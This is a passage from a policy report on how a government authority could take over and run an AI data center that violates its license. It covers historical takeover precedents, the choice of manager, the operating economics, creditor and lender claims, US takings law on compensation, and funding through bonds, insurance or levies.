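Departing employees are another risk to model weights. According to Herald Business' *State audit finds lax security at government research institutes*, a former employee of South Korea's aerospace research institute took a hard drive with 60,956 research files, including material from four classified projects. None of the six audited institutes kept even basic records of hard drive use. The new manager should count the drives and search people's bags, including those of its own staff.

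### The first three months

The manager now has to stop depending on the old operator. It can get a copy of the control software running at the site, replace it with other software, or help the tenants move elsewhere.

A copy is best if the operator supplies the code and enough engineers to explain it. After warning the tenants, the manager can test the copy by cutting the connection to the other state for an hour. If jobs fail, the manager can reconnect and fix the problem. The test should include restarting servers, because a server that still needs the operator's keys may keep running without them until it restarts.

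Replacing the software is slower. On the cluster Lablup describes, training speed fell by 22% when engineers expanded a job from 16 servers to 60, and they had to adjust the system repeatedly to restore it. A storage conflict once made a job take more than eight hours to start. The manager should therefore convert perhaps a tenth of the machines first and keep the rest on the old software until the new system works.

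A main tenant with a 90-day notice period could be gone before the replacement is ready.

### Two British hosting companies

Appointed managers have kept cloud services running, though on ordinary computers. UKCloud hosted systems for Britain's health service, police and government departments. On October 25, 2022, a court ordered its liquidation and made Gareth Allen of the Insolvency Service its official receiver, with two managers from Ernst & Young to help him, according to the Insolvency Service's *Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited and UKCloud Limited*. The government promised to cover his costs, the minister Jeremy Quin told Parliament in *Notification of Contingent Liabilities* (2022).

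The managers first promised customers "business as usual". About a week into November, they raised prices roughly sevenfold and backdated the increase to the start of the month, according to Trendall (2022), in *Cabinet Office warned of ‘serious risk’ to services*. A customer's monthly bill of £50,000 rose to more than £350,000. Before the collapse, one supplier to the health service had estimated that it would need three months to move.

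By late February 2023, every customer had moved and UKCloud's services had ended. In *Contingent Liabilities* (2023), Quin reported no unexpected disruption to public services. This is the government's own assessment, and the government had also said that most departments left before the collapse. The receiver needed up to £20 million at the peak. The Cabinet Office (2024) reported that its first estimate had gone as high as £40 million.

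The managers kept a cloud company running for about four months so that its customers could move elsewhere. Giving tenants time to leave may also be the realistic aim for an AI data center if the operator will not help, although tenants would have trouble finding 50,000 spare chips.

2e2, another British technology company, collapsed in early 2013. Its administrators dismissed 627 people and reportedly kept only four to maintain the data center service, according to The Register's *Stricken 2e2 threatens data centres* (2013). The administrators asked customers for £960,000 to keep the service running until February 15 and said that moving everyone's data could take 16 weeks. The largest running cost listed in ChannelBiz's *2e2 Admins Ask Customers To Cough Up* (2013) was staff, at about £253,000.

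On February 15, an investor bought the data centers and hired Daisy Group, a telecommunications company he chaired, to manage them. The leases on the computers moved to the new owner, and 150 staff kept their jobs, according to The Register's *Daisy Group battles to keep 2e2 managed services user base* (2013). A commercial operator could therefore take over quickly once it had the equipment and staff who knew it.

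### Four possible managers

| Manager | Main strength | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Existing staff under a new head | They know the cluster and already have access | They may be loyal to the operator or have taken part in the breach |
| Commercial data center operator | It can run the building and has experience with tenants | It may want to buy the site cheaply or move tenants to its own buildings |
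| Rival cloud company | It can run a large cluster and supply its own software | It could learn the operator's methods and take its customers |
| National laboratory contractor | It runs large clusters and doesn't sell cloud services | Its government client may want the chips for public projects |

Keeping the existing staff under a new head would usually be the best choice. The British government did this at British Steel, and the Dutch court left most of Nexperia's managers in place. The authority should remove anyone who helped to hide the breach and have an outside engineer check what the remaining staff report. This arrangement fails if the key engineers work for a parent company that can reassign them.

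A commercial data center operator could run the building and hire cluster engineers, but might not know how to supervise them. If it hoped to buy the site, it would also have an incentive to report bad news about the machines, since that could lower the price. The authority could remove this incentive by banning the manager from bidding.

Only a rival cloud company could bring enough people and software to replace everything at once, but it could learn valuable operating methods while there. Data Center World's *Fire in South Korea, Coal's Comeback, and Circular Financing* reports that xAI has sued OpenAI for allegedly hiring its staff to steal knowledge about building data centers quickly. Whether or not the allegation is true, companies worry about losing such knowledge. A rival should send a separate team whose members cannot work on competing projects for a year or so. Even then, the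 main tenant might rather stop its machines than let a rival run the site.

Jackson's water manager hired an engineering company instead of recruiting a workforce, and a contractor from the national laboratories could similarly staff an AI data center. The contractor would have less commercial interest in the tenants' secrets, but moving 30 of its engineers from their current work could weaken a public supercomputer.

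### Supercomputers at US national laboratories

The US Department of Energy owns three of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and contractors run the laboratories that house them. Frontier in Tennessee has more than 37,000 specialized chips, El Capitan in California more than 44,000, and Aurora in Illinois more than 63,000. In the tests used to rank supercomputers, the three together drew about 94 megawatts, close to the power of the example facility. So people outside the commercial cloud companies can run clusters on this scale.

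They had years to prepare, though. The government ordered Aurora in 2015 for delivery in 2018, later redesigned it, and opened it to researchers only in January 2025. The manufacturers' engineers also help install and repair these machines. Most users are scientists whose computing jobs wait in a queue, so a day of maintenance inconveniences them but rarely interrupts a commercial service.

The laboratories provide a better precedent for changing managers than for emergency takeovers. In June 2018, the Department of Energy chose Triad National Security to run Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory that also has supercomputers. Triad replaced the previous contractor on November 1, and most employees stayed. The government already owned the machines, and the two contractors had nearly five months for the handover. A data center license could require the operator to cooperate with a similar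 handover, but a hostile operator would probably do the minimum.

### The fire at South Korea's government data center

A government that owns a data center can fail to keep even the building safe. On September 26, 2025, a fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computers for the South Korean government, shut down hundreds of systems, including postal and tax services.

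Workers had been moving backup batteries. The main contractor had passed the job to another company, which passed it to two unlicensed firms. Those firms did not switch off all the power to the battery racks. Officials at the center never checked the firms' licenses, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The workers also moved the batteries without the manufacturer's help, according to Segye Ilbo's *보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다*.

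An official had earlier refused a fire safety inspection because the server rooms were a security zone. A government-run data center should have an outside inspector with the same powers as an inspector of a private site.

The response was also poor. The center's staff did not cut the power, although their manual required it, and they asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment. The manual was stored on a PC, according to the headline of 김 (2026), *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. A data center should also keep its emergency instructions on paper, since staff need them most when the computers are off.

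Only 54 of the center's 709 systems had disaster recovery, meaning a prepared way to resume work elsewhere. After a week, the government had restored 110 of the 647 systems then counted as affected. It had also lost 858 terabytes of officials' files that had no backup, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. Half of the systems were back after 21 days (*Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored*), and the last ones came back after 95 days.

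The center estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won, while the state auditors estimated 351.1 billion, including costs to society. In September 2026, the government still expected that building disaster recovery for 97 major systems would take until 2028, according to Edaily's *‘행정망 마비’ 되풀이 막을까…윤호중, 화재 1년 국정자원 점검* (2026).

The Daejeon fire is a warning for a takeover because the center failed at basic jobs, such as checking contractors and making backups, that a new manager would also have to do while learning an unfamiliar site. But one fire cannot show that governments run data centers worse than companies do, and a 2022 battery fire at a private South Korean data center disrupted Kakao, the country's main messaging service, for days.

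### Britain's railway operator of last resort

The British government keeps a company ready to run passenger trains if a private operator fails or loses its contract. The company has taken over services many times and is the closest existing model for a standby data center operator.

In September 2021, the UK government announced that it would remove Govia from the Southeastern railway because the company had failed to declare more than £25 million of public money. The state operator took control 19 days later. The trains kept running because nearly everything they needed stayed in place. Drivers and station staff transferred to the new operator, leasing firms owned most of the trains, and a public body already ran the track.

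Private operators also had to keep a handover package with the information a successor would need. For a data center, the package would list accounts, keys, suppliers and known faults.

The results have been mixed. TransPennine Express was canceling about one in six trains in March 2023, two months before the state took over. By 2024–25 the rate was closer to one in twenty. Some of the improvement came from a shorter timetable, and some from an agreement that let drivers work on their days off again. Northern, which the state took over in March 2020, was still among the worst operators for cancellations in 2024. This was partly because many of its staff did not have to work on Sundays, a problem that the change of owner did not by itself solve.

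The state has also run a railway well enough to return it to a private company. It took over the East Coast main line in 2009 after National Express gave up the contract, and the line paid the government about £1 billion before Virgin and Stagecoach began running it in 2015. Their contract failed in 2018, and the state took over again.

A train company is easier to take over than a cloud company because trains, tracks and drivers' skills are fairly standard. If the railway's managers had written secret software that every driver needed, 19 days would not have been enough. The standby rail company also has regular work because it runs several railways at any time. A standby data center operator might wait years for its first emergency and lose its best engineers in the meantime.

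### A public cloud from failed data centers

In *After the AI Crash* (2026), Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposes a more permanent role for the government. If the AI boom collapses, he argues, some data center companies may go bankrupt and sell their sites very cheaply. Governments could buy the sites and create a public cloud, a state-supported computing service alongside private ones.

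Ramzanali suggests building on the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power. Congress could let state AI computing centers and the contractors that manage computing at the national laboratories acquire the failed sites. He adds that public bidders should be careful not to push up prices.

Buying a site would avoid several problems of a temporary takeover. The government would own the chips and could install its own software before opening to users. A bankrupt site might have few tenants left, and engineers would be easier to hire after a crash. The proposal does not estimate how many engineers a public cloud would need or what it would cost to run. Both numbers could be large, even though the chips would soon become outdated.

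Ramzanali's plan is meant for companies that run out of money, so it fits poorly when a company breaks its license while demand is strong. The site would then be expensive, the engineers would have other offers, and the tenants would still be using the machines. A regulator that could add every seized site to a public cloud would also gain from finding violations. The plan would work better as a last resort for a site that no private buyer wants.

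### Which work depends on the operator

| Work | If the operator cooperates | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Building | The manager can probably run it | The manager can probably still run it with the landlord or a contractor |
| Computing cluster | The manager can probably run it with the existing staff | It may work for hours or days, but will probably fail without replacement engineers and software |
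| AI work | The tenants continue | Tenants can continue if the cluster works, but the manager cannot replace them |

Without the operator, hardware failures would slowly reduce the site's capacity. At IBM's failure rates, a manager who could repair nothing would lose 6% to 14% of the servers in three months, so tenants would complain but most servers would still work.

Losing the control software is much worse, because the whole site could become unusable in an afternoon even if every chip still worked. A manager with only a court order and a team of electricians should therefore plan to shut the cluster down safely, save the tenants' data and return it to them. To keep the cluster running against the operator's wishes, the manager would need replacement software that had already worked at that site and engineers who had practiced using it there.

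## Who bears the losses

A manager who can keep the machines running still has to find out whether they earn enough to justify it. Even if the site does no computing, the chips lose value as newer ones arrive, and interest and rent are still due. If D is the chips' monthly loss of value and F is the monthly cost of financing and rent, a closed site loses D + F each month.

A manager who keeps the site open also pays the operating costs that closing would avoid (O), such as electricity, and the extra cost of the takeover (M), such as lawyers and replacement engineers. Subtracting the revenue the manager collects (R) gives a loss of D + F + O + M − R. Closing the site loses D + F, so running it loses less only if R is greater than O + M.

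### The example facility with and without its main tenant

The example facility cost $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of Abilene's cost per megawatt. *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), from the investment newsletter Data Gravity, reports that the AI cloud company CoreWeave spreads the cost of its chips over six years and its rival Nebius over four. If the chips, servers and network account for $2.7 billion of the facility's cost and have a five-year life, midway between these, D is $45 million a month.

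Suppose also that the takeover comes two years after the site opened. The chip owner borrowed $2 billion, to be repaid in equal installments over five years, and still owes $1.2 billion. CoreWeave's August 2026 loan has an interest rate 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). If SOFR is 3.5%, a similar loan would cost the chip owner 9% a year, or $9 million a month in interest. Rent of $11 million a month, which is a guess, brings F to $20 million.

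The operating costs are rougher estimates. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, electricity costs about $6 million a month. Staff might cost $2 million, and repairs, supplier support and insurance another $4 million combined, so O is $12 million. M is the least certain figure, and its value of $8 million is a guess.

Data Gravity reports that the price of renting a chip fell from about $8 an hour in early 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, then recovered to about $2.35 by March 2026. At $2.35, the facility's 50,000 chips earn $86 million a month. Suppose the main tenant rents 80% of them. If the tenant leaves, the manager can switch off the idle machines, which might cut O to $5 million.

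| $ million a month | Closed | Running, main tenant paying | Running, main tenant gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips' loss of value (D) | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Financing and rent (F) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Avoidable operating cost (O) | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| Cost of the takeover (M) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Revenue (R) | 0 | 86 | 17 |
| Loss | 65 | −1 (a small profit) | 61 |

While the main tenant pays, running the site is clearly better than closing it. Even at the October 2025 price, R would be about three times O + M. Without the main tenant, running the site saves only $4 million a month, and M is a guess. Closing would be cheaper if M were above $12 million, or if the rental price fell back to $1.70.

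Disagreement about how long chips last doesn't affect this choice. A four-year life raises D to $56 million and a six-year life lowers it to $38 million, whether the site is open or closed.

The manager should rent out the idle machines, even at a very low price. A chip that draws two kilowatts uses about 16 cents of electricity an hour, so a customer paying 50 cents an hour would still reduce the loss. The manager would have difficulty finding customers who want to move onto a site during a takeover.

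### The value of a running cluster

The monthly figures leave out the chips' resale value. Data Gravity cites estimates that a two- or three-year-old cluster is worth 50% to 70% of its original price to a buyer who takes it over while it is still running. If the seller has to remove the machines and sell them separately, they might bring 30% to 50%.

For the example facility, the midpoints of those ranges are $1.62 billion for a running cluster and $1.08 billion for separate machines. The $540 million difference could justify running the site at a loss for several months if a buyer is likely. But these estimates rest on little evidence. The broadest public record of used-chip sales covers 10,911 units sold for $26.3 million over three years, according to Data Gravity, while the example facility has 50,000 chips.

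A manager can also run out of cash at a site that is worth keeping open. Each month, the chip owner has to pay $9 million of interest and $11 million of rent, and repay $33 million of its loan. With the main tenant paying, $66 million is left after operations and maintenance, which covers those bills. With the tenant gone, only $4 million is left, and the shortfall would be $49 million a month, or almost $300 million over six months.

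The formula also leaves out harm to customers. If a hospital's software runs on the machines, the losses from an outage could far exceed the hospital's monthly bill. An authority might reasonably keep the site open when R is less than O + M, but somebody would have to pay the difference.

### Who loses under each kind of takeover

The legal form of the takeover affects who bears the losses but has little effect on their total. The table assumes that the order covers only the operator, except under direct operation, where the state takes possession of the whole site.

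| | Receivership | Direct operation by the state | Trusteeship | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's shareholders | Creditors come first, so they may get nothing | Lose the profits and may claim compensation | Keep the profits and losses | Get the price, minus debts |
| Chip lenders | Can claim the chips if payments stop, unless a judge makes them wait | Rely on the government's payments to the chip owner | Same risk as before, plus the risk that the tenant leaves | Rely on the buyer to keep renting the chips |
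| Landlord | Usually gets new rent, but may lose old rent | Gets compensation for the use of the building | Gets rent while the operator has money | Gets a new tenant, or an empty building |
| Power supplier | May lose on old bills | The government pays | May lose if the operator fails | The buyer pays new bills |
| Customers | May lose money they paid in advance | Depend on the government to honor their contracts | Keep their contracts | Depend on what the buyer agrees to take on |
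| Taxpayers | Pay if the receiver needs a subsidy | Pay running losses and compensation | Pay if the company needs a rescue | Pay little if a buyer appears |

In a receivership, the chip owner bears most of the $61 million monthly loss after the main tenant has left, because its chips lose value while earning almost nothing. The chip owner's shareholders lose first, then its lenders. The operator's shareholders may lose their whole investment, but it may not be worth much, since the operator owns neither the chips nor the building.

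If the government runs the site, most of the same loss moves to taxpayers, because it would owe the chip owner and the landlord for the use of their property. If a court set fair rent at $65 million a month, enough to cover D and F, the government would have only $4 million a month of net revenue to offset it. Six months would cost taxpayers about $366 million. The British Steel case shows that such a bill can keep growing when no buyer is ready.

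Under a trusteeship, the company's own cash covers the shortfall at first. When that runs out, the trustee needs new money, as Gazprom Germania's trustee did, or has to hand the company to a receiver.

In a forced sale, the loss falls mainly on the seller, because a deadline tends to lower the price. A buyer who expects the main tenant to leave would subtract the future shortfall from its offer. The operator's business could easily be worth less than nothing, in which case the authority would have to pay someone to take it.

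### The order in which creditors are paid

As in a bank failure, secured lenders come first, up to the value of their collateral. In a liquidation under the federal Bankruptcy Code, the rest of the money normally goes to these claims in order:

1. the costs of running the case, including the trustee's fees;
2. certain wages, customer deposits and taxes, up to legal limits;
3. ordinary debts, such as unpaid bills;
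4. fines and penalties that do not compensate anyone for a loss;
5. shareholders.

In bankruptcy, fines come near the bottom of the payment order so that other creditors don't pay for the company's offenses. A licensing authority therefore can't count on collecting a large fine from an insolvent operator. A judge running a receivership outside bankruptcy has more freedom, but usually follows a similar order.

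At the example facility, how much creditors and shareholders recover depends largely on the price of the chips. If the chip owner sells a running cluster for $1.62 billion, its lenders recover all of the $1.2 billion they are owed, and $420 million is left for other creditors and shareholders. If it sells the machines separately for $1.08 billion, the lenders are $120 million short.

The operator's creditors would probably do worse. They can include customers, who often pay AI cloud companies part of the price in advance. CoreWeave's customers pay 15% to 25% of the contract's value this way, according to Data Gravity. If the main tenant has a year left on a three-year contract and its advance payment is credited evenly over the term, it would still have $120 million to $210 million at stake.

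Suppose the operator owes $150 million in refunds to the tenant and $50 million in unpaid bills, and has $75 million of its own. The receiver's costs take $20 million, and wages and taxes take $5 million. The remaining $50 million pays 25 cents on the dollar, so the tenant would get back $37.5 million.

This gives the main tenant a reason to stay, because a manager who keeps its contract going can honor the advance payment in full. But if the tenant prepaid a fifth of its contract, honoring that prepayment cuts its monthly payment from $69 million to $55 million. That drop is just enough to eliminate the $13 million left over each month after the operating, takeover, rent and loan bills.

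A judge can sometimes let a receiver borrow money and repay it ahead of older debts. The older lenders will object unless the new loan protects their collateral. Their objection would be reasonable if the main tenant had left and the loan only covered another month of losses.

### Loans secured on chips

Lenders that finance chips rely heavily on the customer's contract. In 2023 CoreWeave put its chips and customer contracts into a separate company, which borrowed $2.3 billion from lenders led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone. The customers' payments were supposed to repay the whole loan before the chips became obsolete. According to the financial news service 9fin, this addressed the lenders' biggest worry, the chips' future value.

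CoreWeave's three loans in 2026 show how much the customers matter. Data Gravity notes that the hardware behind the loans is broadly the same.

| Loan | Customers behind it | Interest above SOFR |
|---|---|---|
| March, $8.5 billion | One large cloud company with strong credit | 2.25 points |
| May, $3.1 billion | Two customers with weaker credit | 4.5 points |
| August, $2.6 billion | A mixed group, with contracts averaging three years | 5.5 points |

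The March loan was the first of its kind to get an investment-grade rating, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026). CoreWeave (2026) announced that the May loan was rated Ba2 and BB+, which are below investment grade. The August loan lasts about two years longer than the average contract, according to CoreWeave (2026), so its lenders are betting that CoreWeave can rent out the chips again.

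In a takeover, losing the main tenant therefore damages the collateral even if every chip still works. Data Gravity searched the August loan agreement for terms such as "appraisal" and "loan-to-value" and found none. The lenders had not agreed on how to value the machines without the contracts.

Lenders also want to control where the chips are. Under the March loan, each chip must be at an approved site and tied to a specific deployment, and the lenders must have a contractual right to enter the building, according to The Energy Mag's *From MinerFi to ComputeFi* (2026). In a related arrangement, a separate company owns the chips and leases them to the AI company. After a missed payment, the owner can sell the chips or use them elsewhere, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *GPU-Based Financing in the Global Data Center Market*. A manager with a working cluster could therefore have a lender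 arrive to remove the chips some weeks later.

A takeover might cause a default even if the borrower has made every payment. Many loan agreements let lenders demand early repayment when control of the borrower changes or a receiver takes over. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for the May loan defines a change in control as a break in a chain of ownership. The parent must control and own all of a holding company, which must own all of the next company, and so on down to the borrower and its subsidiaries.

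The chain starts below CoreWeave's shareholders, so a trustee who voted the shares in the parent would probably leave it intact. A trustee who took over the votes in the borrowing subsidiary could break it. A licensing authority should check this wording before deciding which company's votes to seek.

If the lenders could demand immediate repayment, the borrower might owe more than the loan itself. CoreWeave's May loan adds a charge for early repayment after a default. In the first year, the charge is a "make-whole" amount, which normally compensates lenders for interest they will no longer receive. It is 2% in the second year, or $62 million if CoreWeave has borrowed the full $3.1 billion, and 1% in the third.

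The agreement also contains a cash trap, which usually keeps money in a restricted account instead of letting the borrower pass it to the borrower's owner. It takes effect when a serious breach allows either side to end a major customer contract. A manager who planned to fund the takeover with tenants' payments might need the lenders' permission to use them.

Still, the lenders may not want to seize the chips. At the example facility, they would recover everything if the cluster were sold while running but lose $120 million if the machines were sold separately, so they would probably prefer to wait if they trusted the manager. The authority could make them more likely to wait by requiring, as a license condition, that they agree in writing not to treat a takeover as a default for 180 days.

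### What the US government would owe

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, but not for every loss it causes. This difference matters a great deal to the choice between closing a data center and taking it over.

In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to stop work so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent wartime uses. The government never took possession of the mines. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing. A government may therefore owe less if it closes a data center than if it takes the center over and keeps it open, which gives officials a financial reason to choose closure even though it destroys more value.

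**Paying for temporary use.** The Army took over a laundry in Omaha in November 1942 to wash soldiers' clothes and kept it until March 1946. Most of the 180 employees stayed, and one of the three brothers who were its main owners remained as manager. But the laundry could no longer serve its regular customers.

In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed the rent the laundry plant would probably have brought on the market. It upheld an award of $70,000 a year plus $45,776 for unusual wear to the machinery. It also held, five to four, that the government must pay for the temporary loss of the laundry's customer relationships if the owners could prove that these had a market value. The dissenters objected that the Army had never used those relationships.

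The *Kimball* rule bases compensation on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. If an authority took over the example facility and used the chips for its own research, it could owe the operator rent for the machines and compensation for customers who left. If it kept serving the same customers and handed them back, the operator would have lost less. The claim for unusual wear would be hard to settle, because engineers would need records of the chips' condition on the day of the takeover.

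**Paying for operating losses.** The U.S. government seized most of the country's coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike. It required mine officials to act as its agents, fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property!" One company, Pewee Coal, lost $36,128.96 while the government controlled its mine. The trial court awarded the company only $2,241.26, mainly for higher wages that the government had told it to pay.

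The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), but no opinion had a majority. Four justices thought that a government running a business keeps the profits and bears the losses, unless the parties agree otherwise. They thought this applied even if the company might have lost more without the seizure. The four dissenters would have awarded nothing, because the company had not shown that the government took anything of value or made its losses worse.

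Justice Stanley Reed cast the deciding vote. He agreed that the government had taken the mine but thought it should pay only for losses it had caused. Otherwise, he warned, the public would have to cover the ordinary losses of any failing railroad or mine the government took over in an emergency. Lower courts generally follow the narrowest opinion that supports the result, which is probably his.

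Under Reed's rule, who bears the lost rent at the example facility could depend on why the main tenant left. If the tenant left because it didn't trust the new manager, the government might owe compensation. If it had already given notice because of the operator's breach, the operator and the chip owner would bear the loss.

**Ordering the owner to operate at a loss.** An authority might try to avoid these bills by leaving the owner in charge and ordering it to keep the site open. Louisiana tried this with a lumber company's railroad, which was losing more than $1,500 a month. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brooks-Scanlon Company v. Railroad Commission of Louisiana* (1920), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the state could not make the company run the railroad at a loss, even if its sawmills were profitable. The court added in *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Eastern Texas Co.* (1924)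 that an owner facing certain losses may stop operating and sell what it can salvage.

The rule has limits. Holmes accepted that a state could hold a railroad to a duty in its charter, even an unprofitable one, as long as the railroad used its charter powers. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co. v. United States* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a challenge to below-cost rates for carrying certain vegetables, because the railroads did not claim to be losing money on their whole business, or even on fresh vegetables as a whole.

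A license could use the charter exception by requiring the operator to keep the site running for a fixed period, such as 180 days, after it loses the right to take new customers. An operator that accepted this duty in return for its license would have a weaker complaint than one that received a surprise order. A requirement with no end date would probably be much harder to defend.

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the insurer AIG $85 billion to keep it out of bankruptcy. In return the government received 79.9% of the company. It later sold its shares for a gain of at least $17.6 billion, and AIG repaid the loan with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued the government for more than $20 billion.

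The trial court found that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the shares, but it awarded no money because without the loan the existing shares would have been worth nothing. On appeal, the Federal Circuit threw out the finding of illegality in *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017). It held that the claim over the 79.9% stake belonged to AIG, whose board had refused to sue, and that Starr could not bring it directly. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

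Because of how the appeals court disposed of the claim, the zero award is a weak precedent. The ruling on who may sue matters more for a takeover. If a trustee elects the operator's board and that board refuses to sue the government, the shareholders could have a valid complaint that nobody brings. A takeover statute should let the owner sue in the company's name, at the owner's expense.

### Whether the operator's violation reduces the bill

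The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided how much a licensed operator's own violation reduces its compensation after a temporary takeover. The answer probably depends on what the government took and what would have happened without the takeover.

The best argument for paying less is that an operator without a license has no lawful business to lose. Before the takeover, the example facility earned about $9 million a month after operating, financing and depreciation costs. A buyer would pay much less for that income if the authority had validly withdrawn permission to earn it. Under *Kimball*, the owner must also bear losses from ordinary regulation.

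The government could also argue that closure would have been worse for the business. If the government could have shut the site without paying compensation, the business would have lost $65 million a month, compared with $61 million under a manager after the main tenant left. On Reed's reasoning, the takeover made nobody worse off. The trial court in the AIG case used a similar comparison when it awarded nothing. But the four justices who joined the main *Pewee* opinion rejected this kind of comparison for operating losses, so the government could not be sure of winning.

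There is also a good argument that an operator doesn't forfeit its property to the government by breaking a license condition. Section 188 of the Atomic Energy Act requires just compensation even though the plant's owner has lost its license, so Congress evidently did not think a violation canceled the duty to pay. The government can sometimes confiscate property used in a crime without paying for it, but this requires its own legal authority and procedure.

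Even if the authority won completely against the operator, it would save little money at the example facility. The operator's profit was about $9 million a month, while fair rent for the chips and building might be $65 million. The chip owner and the landlord did nothing wrong, so the operator's breach is a poor reason to refuse them rent. The chip owner could also argue that it would have hired a lawful operator if the authority had let it.

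Contracts can change which of these companies is compensated. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a tenant whose lease ends automatically when the government takes the property has given up its claim, so the landlord gets the money. A license could require the operator's contracts to end automatically after a serious breach. The operator would then not be paid for losing those contracts, but a receiver or trustee might need some of them.

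Taxpayers can also pay more than a court would have ordered. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, reported in 2026 that the Interior Department had paid offshore wind developers about $2.7 billion in four months to give up nine federal leases. The money came from the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account for legal judgments and settlements. TotalEnergies received $928 million, although its lease gave it no apparent claim to payment. Seven states sued, arguing that the payments were illegal, and the case was pending.

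The same article notes that the law on leasing Energy Department land for data centers contains no formula for compensating a company whose lease the government ends. A takeover statute should include such a formula. The formula could give the chip owner and the landlord market rent, compensate the operator only for property it lost, and subtract any unpaid fines from the operator's share.

### Paying for a takeover in advance

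To give the manager cash before a court settles these claims, the license could require a bond, insurance or an industry levy.

Under a bond, a bank or insurer promises to pay the authority a fixed amount if the operator breaks specified conditions. A $60 million bond would cover three months of operations and maintenance at the example facility with no revenue. If the bond cost 2% a year, which is a guess, the operator would pay $1.2 million annually. The issuer would try to recover any payout from the operator, so the operator would still have a reason to comply.

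The guarantee must come from someone other than the operator. Several large US coal companies had guaranteed their own mine cleanup costs and then went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, when regulators might have needed those guarantees. A bond should also pay on the authority's demand, with any dispute resolved afterwards, because the cash could run out before the parties settle whether a breach was serious.

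Insurance could cover a larger and less predictable loss, but policies normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and an operator that keeps ignoring orders is acting deliberately. Insurance would therefore be more useful to the landlord, the chip owner and the customers, who could insure themselves against someone else's breach.

An insurer might also reduce the number of takeovers by limiting careless behavior. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways insurers do this, such as charging riskier customers more, leaving part of each loss uninsured and inspecting customers' operations. Trout acknowledges that insurers sometimes do this badly, for example by underpricing risk to win business. Insurance helps overall only if these controls prevent more harm than the coverage encourages.

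Trout recommends requiring major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialized insurer they own together. He would not let a company meet the requirement with an insurer it owns alone. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks. His proposal covers damage from AI systems, not the cost of replacing an operator, but a jointly owned insurer could employ engineers who know the members' sites, and their knowledge would also help a new manager.

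With a levy, every license holder pays into a common fund, as banks do for deposit insurance. Covering six months without the main tenant at the example facility would take roughly $300 million. If licensed data centers had a combined capacity of 10,000 megawatts, the levy would be about $30,000 per megawatt, and the example facility would pay a one-time $3 million. Covering the same six months at a site the size of Abilene would take about $2.4 billion, eight times as much.

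| | Bond | Insurance | Industry levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays at first | The operator | Each insured company | All license holders |
| Speed | Days, if it pays on demand | Perhaps months, if the insurer disputes the claim | Days, once the fund is full |
| Main weakness | The amount may be too small | It may exclude deliberate breaches | Careful companies pay for careless ones |

A bond to cover the first three months and a levy-financed fund for larger losses would probably work better together than either alone. The bond would make the operator pay first, and the authority could draw on the fund if the main tenant left. The authority could then charge the operator for the money it drew, although an operator with few assets might never repay it.

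A fall in demand for AI would strain all these sources at once. Data Gravity points out that customers, lenders and chip suppliers all rely on continued demand. Nvidia, for example, has guaranteed $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold capacity, but it would have to pay when its own sales were probably weak too. A fund should therefore hold government bonds or cash instead of promises from AI companies.

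### Whether expected rescue encourages risk

People take less care when someone else will pay for their mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. Trout calls it "charity hazard" when a company takes more risk because it expects government help. If operators and their lenders expect the authority to keep every large data center open, they have less reason to avoid a takeover.

This argument is weaker for the operator's owners than for everyone who deals with the operator. Shareholders who expect to lose their investment, and managers who expect to lose their jobs, still have good reason to comply. But a lender that expects its monthly payment under any manager has little reason to check whether the operator obeys its license, and a tenant has less reason to arrange a second supplier.

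CoreWeave's lenders charge 3.25 percentage points more when they think its customers are less reliable, or $32.5 million a year on each $1 billion borrowed. A lender could similarly charge more to a chip owner that hired an operator with a poor compliance record. If the authority promised to cover every loan payment, the owner would pay nothing extra for hiring a careless operator.

If the authority refused all help, it might avoid takeovers that were worth making. It could instead pay for the work that keeps customers connected and let investors bear more of the loss. After the main tenant left the example facility, pausing loan repayments for six months while still paying interest and rent would cut the monthly shortfall from $49 million to $16 million. The fund would then need about $100 million instead of almost $300 million.

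The other $200 million would remain despite the pause. After six months, the lenders would still be owed $1.2 billion, while the chips securing the loan would have lost another $270 million of value. If the lenders knew about the pause when they made the loan, they would probably ask for a higher interest rate. That would make the data center more expensive to build, but knowing about the pause would also give the lenders a reason to check the operator's record before the chips arrived.

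## Legal authority today, proposed laws and safeguards against misuse

A bond or levy to fund takeovers is useful only if the law permits them. No country appears to license AI data centers on condition that they follow AI safety rules, or to let officials take over a site that breaks such rules.

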